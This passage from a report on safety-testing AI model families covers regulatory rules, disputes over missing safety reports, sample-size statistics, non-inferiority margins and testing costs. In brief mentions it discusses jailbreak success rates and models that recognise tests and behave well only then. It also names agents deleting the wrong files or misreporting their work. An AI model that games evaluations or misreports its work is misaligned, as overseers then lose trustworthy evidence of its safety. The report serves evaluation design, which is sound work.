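The EU Code covers the premium mode most clearly, because it recognizes that extra computing can change a model's capabilities. SB 53 doesn't specify whether running the same weights 16 times "modifies" the model. Google DeepMind's lighter check normally follows a round of training, so it might not happen if the developer adds a premium mode later without further training.

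What is required for an update depends largely on which earlier version the developer compares it with. If five updates each raise a hacking score by 4 points, each gain looks small compared with the previous version, but the total is 20 points. Google DeepMind would catch this gradual increase because it compares a new version with the last one that had a full assessment. The EU's rule for reference models has a similar effect. OpenAI's framework doesn't specify a baseline. It also uses the word "unexpectedly", and a developer that trains a model for coding expects it to improve, so the gain may not count. The framework's general rule would still apply if the update had a plausible chance of reaching a new threshold.

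### Complaints about particular versions

Several disputes have been about whether a release was the kind that required a safety report. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not have a separate system card because it was not a frontier model. The framework OpenAI published a day later also uses the term "frontier model" without defining it numerically.

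In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking an international safety commitment when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Google had labeled the first release experimental. If a developer can postpone its report by labeling a widely available model experimental, it can also postpone outside scrutiny, even if it has tested the model privately.

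The Midas Project, a watchdog group, brought a complaint under SB 53 in February 2026. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, without the protections against misalignment that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It argued that the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. Although the dispute concerned safeguards rather than proxy results, it shows that unclear wording in a company's policy can become a legal question.

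No regulator appears to have announced an enforcement action over a developer's use of one version's results for another.

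## How should a whole family be tested?

A developer can check a whole family without running every test in full on every version. The procedure below concentrates testing where a bad result is most likely and uses shorter tests to check for unexpected problems elsewhere.

1. List every combination of model, reasoning effort, premium mode, harness and safeguard setting that users can get.
2. For each kind of test, choose the combination likely to do worst and run the full test on it.
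3. Give every other combination a short test with some of the same prompts.
4. Run the full test on any combination that could be worse than the first by more than a margin fixed beforehand.
5. Publish a list of the combinations that had no full test, with the reason for each omission.

### Choosing where to run the full test

Without a list of combinations, neither the developer nor its readers can tell what the tests leave out. The list should include old snapshots that customers still use and, for open-weight models, the main companies that host them. Two hosts may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, according to guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore advises outside testers to record the model version, the host, the reasoning effort and whether the safeguards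 were on.

The best place for the full test depends on what the developer wants to measure.

| Kind of test | Combination for the full test | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Strongest weights, most computing, best harness, filters off | Predict it from general ability |
| Safeguards | The one that resists attack least | Run the short test on all combinations first |
| Alignment | The one that misbehaves most | Run the short test on all combinations first |

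When testing for dangerous capabilities, the developer should also test at one lower effort level, because models fail some tasks at maximum effort that they solve with less effort. A specialist model needs its own full test in its field.

The argument from the largest model fails for alignment, so the developer has to run a short test before choosing which combination to test in full. A combination may do worst in the short test by chance, so the developer should use new prompts for the rest of the full test and report those results separately. NAAIMES similarly advises capability testers not to report results from the questions they used to adjust the setup.

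When the developer discloses what it left out, readers can check its reasoning. They can do this for GPT-6 Luna's exemption from the Critical biology tests, but not for the missing results on GPT-6 Astra Pro.

### How many runs a clean result needs

Suppose a version misbehaves with probability *p* in each run. The chance of seeing no misbehavior in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

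*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The true rate is probably below 1% after 300 clean runs and below 0.1% after 3,000. Hanley and Lippman-Hand warned in 1983 that seeing no events does not show the risk is zero (cited in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, 2026).

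The rule works only if the runs are independent. If a tester sends 30 prompts 10 times each and the model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the 300 runs provide little more information than 30 runs, which would give an upper limit of about 10%. Some repetition is still useful. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, with the majority of 20 answers to the same prompt. The verdict from a single answer matched the verdict from the 20 answers 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three answers matched it 95% of the time.

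A family with three sizes, four effort levels and two harnesses has 24 combinations. Showing that each misbehaves in at most 1% of runs would take 300 runs per combination, or 7,200 in total, for one test. Even then, if all 24 misbehaved in 1% of runs, each would have about a 5% chance of showing no misbehavior, and there would be about a 70% chance that at least one showed none. Reducing that 70% to 5% would take more than 600 runs per combination, or nearly 15,000 in total.

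Short tests greatly reduce the work. Suppose the developer will accept a combination whose failure rate is up to 3 percentage points higher than that of the fully tested one. If a combination has no failures in 100 runs, its failure rate is probably below 3%. The fully tested combination's rate can't be below zero, so the gap between them is probably below 3 points too.

| Plan | Runs | Upper limits if every run is clean |
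|---|---|---|
| Full test on all 24 | 7,200 | 1% for all 24 |
| Full test on 1, short test on 23 | 2,600 | 1% for 1, 3% for 23 |
| Full test on 1, short test on 6 | 900 | 1% for 1, 3% for 6, none for 17 |

The smallest plan changes one setting at a time. Starting from the fully tested combination, the developer tries the two other sizes, the three other effort levels and the other harness. The middle plan takes 2,600 runs whether the short tests come first or last, so the developer can do 100 runs on each of the 24 combinations and then choose the worst one for 200 more.

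Any misbehavior in a short test should trigger the other 200 runs, because one failure in 100 raises the upper limit to about 4.7%. If this happened with five combinations, the middle plan would grow to 3,600 runs, half as many as the full grid.

### Showing that one version is not much worse than another

When even the fully tested combination sometimes fails, the developer can use a non-inferiority test to look for evidence that one version is not worse than another by more than a set margin. The test is more sensitive when both versions are given the same prompts, since some prompts are harder than others for every version.

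Suppose a developer sends 400 prompts to a flagship and a smaller model, having fixed the margin at 3 points.

| | Smaller model passes | Smaller model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagship passes** | 370 | 10 |
| **Flagship fails** | 6 | 14 |

The flagship fails on 20 prompts (5%) and the smaller model on 24 (6%), a difference of 1 point. Only the 16 prompts on which the models disagree provide information about the difference. The smaller model alone fails on 10 of these, and the flagship alone fails on 6. The standard error of the difference is √(10 + 6 − (10 − 6)²/400) / 400, or about 1 point. The upper limit of a one-sided 95% test is 1 + 1.645 × 1.0, or about 2.6 points, which is below 3, so the smaller model passes. If the developer had used different prompts for the two models and found the same failure rates, the upper limit would have been about 3.7 points, and the smaller model would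 not have passed.

Suppose the developer uses only 100 prompts. The flagship fails on 5 and the smaller model on 6, and their results differ on 5 of the prompts. The difference in failure rates is again 1 point, but the upper limit on that difference is about 4.7 points, so the smaller model might fail almost twice as often as the flagship. In both examples, the developer could truthfully report "no significant difference". This is weak evidence of safety, because a developer can always get that result by using too few prompts.

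A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models, both directly and in three harnesses, and collected 60,112 scored answers. One harness, which let the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools, lowered the combined safety score by 0.8 points. The drop was statistically significant but within the 2-point margin that Gringras had registered in advance. With enough data, almost any difference becomes significant, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes about its own sample of more than 11,000 paired trials.

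Researchers have already used such margins to test changes in how a provider runs a model. Speculative decoding saves time by having a small model draft text for a larger one to check. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) compared answers with and without it and found them equivalent within 3 points in 25 of 27 comparisons. The other two were capability tests with an observed difference of exactly zero, for which the statistical formula did not work. *SafeStart* (2026) also used a 3-point margin to test a method for protecting safety when a provider activates fewer parts of a model to reduce computation.

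The right margin depends on the purpose. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, uses a 10-point margin to judge whether the two languages are equally hard. For a model that gives harmful help in 5% of cases, the same margin would allow the rate to triple. On a capability test, the margin should be smaller than the tested model's distance from the danger threshold. GPT-6 Sol was less than a point from the threshold on one biology test, so a sibling would need its own full test.

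Strict margins require many prompts. If two versions are equally safe, an 80% chance of showing it takes about 6.2 × *s* / *m*² prompts, where *s* is the share of prompts on which they disagree and *m* is the margin. With disagreement on 4% of prompts, as in the example, a 3-point margin takes about 275 prompts, a 2-point margin about 620 and a 1-point margin about 2,500. A test of 100 prompts would support only a 5-point margin. Short tests therefore save the most prompts when misbehavior is rare and the developer can tolerate a difference of a few points.

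The developer has to set the margin before it sees the results. Otherwise it could find a gap of 4 points and decide that 5 is acceptable. It also has to choose the scoring method in advance. Gringras found that scoring refusals by keywords instead of with an AI judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. A developer can also publish the tightest margin that its data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* does. In the 400-prompt example this is 2.6 points, so a customer who needs a margin of 2 can see that the evidence is insufficient.

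### What short tests can miss

A combination that misbehaves in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of getting through 100 runs without a failure. For severe harms, even much lower rates matter, and running enough prompts to detect them soon becomes impractical. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates what a clean result can show with a budget of 100,000 prompts. If the harm occurs less than about once in 70,000 prompts, a clean result changes the odds between that rate and half that rate by less than a factor of two.

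Kaur proposes a test that separates safe models from unsafe ones more sharply. If a red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts that produce no harmful response in a test for a one-in-a-thousand harm. These success rates are illustrative, and a tester would have to estimate the real ones. But they suggest that a developer should have skilled attackers look for rare, severe failures in a few well-chosen versions, and use short automated tests for more common problems.

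Testing one setting at a time can miss effects that occur only in combination. One of Gringras's harnesses splits a task into parts, has the model work on each and then combines the answers. On a test of flattery, this made Claude Opus 4.6's score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4's 18.8 points better, while the average across models barely changed. Part of the effect came from the measurement, because the harness usually removed the multiple-choice options from the partial tasks. These models also came from different developers, and members of one family may react more alike. The result is still a reason to test all 23 other combinations briefly if the developer has the resources, and never to average their results.

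An easy test can also miss a real difference between versions. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% on a virology test when they had to pick one correct answer. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) reports that o3 scored 44% and o1 35% when the test's designers required every correct answer. A short test should therefore include questions hard enough to show differences between versions.

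If a model recognizes tests and behaves well only in them, running more tests will not solve the problem. Kaur points out that all the results would then reflect one decision by the model, so more prompts would add little information. Monitoring real use, as Anthropic does with its staff's use, is a better way to look for this behavior.

### Existing proposals

The most detailed proposal for reporting is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge and skills. It draws on advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report can satisfy each of its 28 criteria fully, partly or not at all. Three of the criteria directly concern model families.

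- The report must identify the tested versions, whether any was identical to the released one, and which safeguards were on. If the developer tested only other versions, full credit requires an estimate of how their capability differs from the released model's.
- It must give a margin of error and the number of runs.
- It must give results under other important test conditions, such as different tools or safeguards, or state that the developer did no such tests.

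All the information must be in one document. It would count against a card if readers had to look up basic details of the tests in earlier cards, as they often do with OpenAI's and Google's cards.

STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could score well with poor tests. It also doesn't require a developer to test each member of a family. Its rule about capability differences could easily be extended to siblings and premium modes, and OpenAI would then have to estimate how much more Astra Pro can do than Astra. But a short description in words is enough to satisfy the rule.

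Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts scored most of the tests independently, settled their disagreements with a third, and sent the results to the companies for comment. Of the 23 criteria in their tally, 8 were fully met by at least one report and another 8 were partly met by at least one. No report met the other 7, which include a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities and a statement of which results would have changed the conclusion.

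| Report | Criteria at least partly met on its best-documented test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

These scores are too old to describe current cards, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was already becoming more detailed.

Future of Life Institute's index *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists, for one model from each of eight companies, whether the final safety tests were run on the released version. It confirms this for the biology and chemistry tests of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai, but not for those of Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Because the index covers only one model per company, it doesn't show whether the rest of the family was tested. For example, OpenAI's entry is for GPT-5, and OpenAI had not repeated most of the tests on GPT-5 Pro.

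The NAAIMES guidance from July 2026 covers more of the testing process. It recommends calculating in advance how many questions a test needs, starting with small runs, and using worst-case statistics to assess risk. But it is mainly about automated capability tests and excludes red-teaming and tests of how models tend to behave, where the differences within a family are hardest to predict. It also does not cover what a tester with limited resources should do first.

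In March 2026, the two researchers who accidentally ran GPT-5.2 Pro proposed that an existing organization assign one to three people to test important models soon after release, whether or not the developer had published its own results. In a more ambitious version, the team would also develop new tests, look inside models for signs that they were hiding abilities, and present the findings to policymakers. The researchers saw cost as the main obstacle but reported early interest from possible funders.

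Such a team could run the paired short tests on any version the public can use and repeat them after an update. It could not switch off the filters or obtain a helpful-only version, so it would learn more about the product than about the model's full abilities. Its results would also arrive after users had access. Its tests would therefore be a useful check on the developer's list of omissions but a poor replacement for tests before release.

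### Is it worth the cost and delay?

Cost is a weak objection to running automated tests of short answers on a whole family. A request with 1,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output costs 11 cents at GPT-6 Astra's list prices. Even if every version were as expensive as Astra, all 7,200 runs would cost about $800, plus the cost of grading the answers.

The objection is much stronger for long tasks. The median successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest network cost $168. At that price, 300 runs would cost about $50,000 and 7,200 would cost $1.2 million. Developers can avoid most of this expense because a capability test rarely needs 300 runs. A single success shows that the model can do the task, and it makes sense to look for that success in the strongest version. Premium modes are also expensive for outsiders, as the accidental test of GPT-5.2 Pro showed.

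Expert time is harder to save. In Anthropic's biology test of Mythos 5.2, 32 participants had up to 16 hours each, or 512 hours in total. Repeating the test for 24 combinations could take more than 12,000 hours. It makes sense to run such studies on one version and use tests that need less expert time to check whether another version might do better. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's AI evaluation institute gives similar advice. The institute recommends first deciding which results would change a decision, then starting with light tests and moving to more thorough ones if the light tests reveal something.

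Delay is a smaller problem for the developer than for outside testers. A developer with enough computers can test 24 combinations at once, so most of the extra delay comes from people reading the results. It can also release the fully tested version first and hold back the others, as Google did with Deep Think for Gemini 3 Pro. Outside testers have a harder time keeping up when a family grows as fast as GPT-6 did. They will probably have to keep focusing on the strongest models unless developers give them earlier access or they get more staff.

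### Would publishing the results help attackers?

A list of weak or untested versions could show an attacker where to start. But an attacker can also find a weak version by trying each one, and OpenAI has already published jailbreak results for its smaller models. A general description such as "not tested at maximum effort" reveals far less than a working jailbreak or a question about a particular pathogen.

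Several proposals keep dangerous details private. Under STREAM, a developer can leave them out if an independent body has seen them and confirms the important points. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, suggests dividing biological test results into those for the public, for trusted experts and for no one outside the developer. SecureBio removes hazardous details from its reports but indicates whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions, and it does not let developers remove results because they are unfavorable. The hazard objection therefore justifies withholding prompts and methods, and perhaps delaying news of a serious weakness until the developer has fixed it, but it doesn't justify hiding which versions the developer tested.

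### Do strong safeguards make the extra tests unnecessary?

Differences between the models matter less if the same filters protect every version. OpenAI's filters for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of dangerous biology cases on a deliberately difficult set. If they caught the same share for GPT-6, regardless of whether the model itself refused, severe biology jailbreaks would succeed against Luna in roughly 1.4% of cases instead of 27%, and against Astra in roughly 0.1% instead of 1.8%.

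The filters would greatly reduce the danger from both models, but Luna would still be about 15 times as easy to exploit. The calculation may also understate the danger from Luna, which has older classifiers than Sol. A developer that relies on this argument should at least briefly test the filters with each model they protect.

If such a test shows that the filters work equally well everywhere, the objection is reasonable for misuse, and the developer can test each model's refusals less. The objection is weak for alignment, because filters that look for dangerous biology or hacking won't stop an agent from deleting the wrong files or misreporting its own work.
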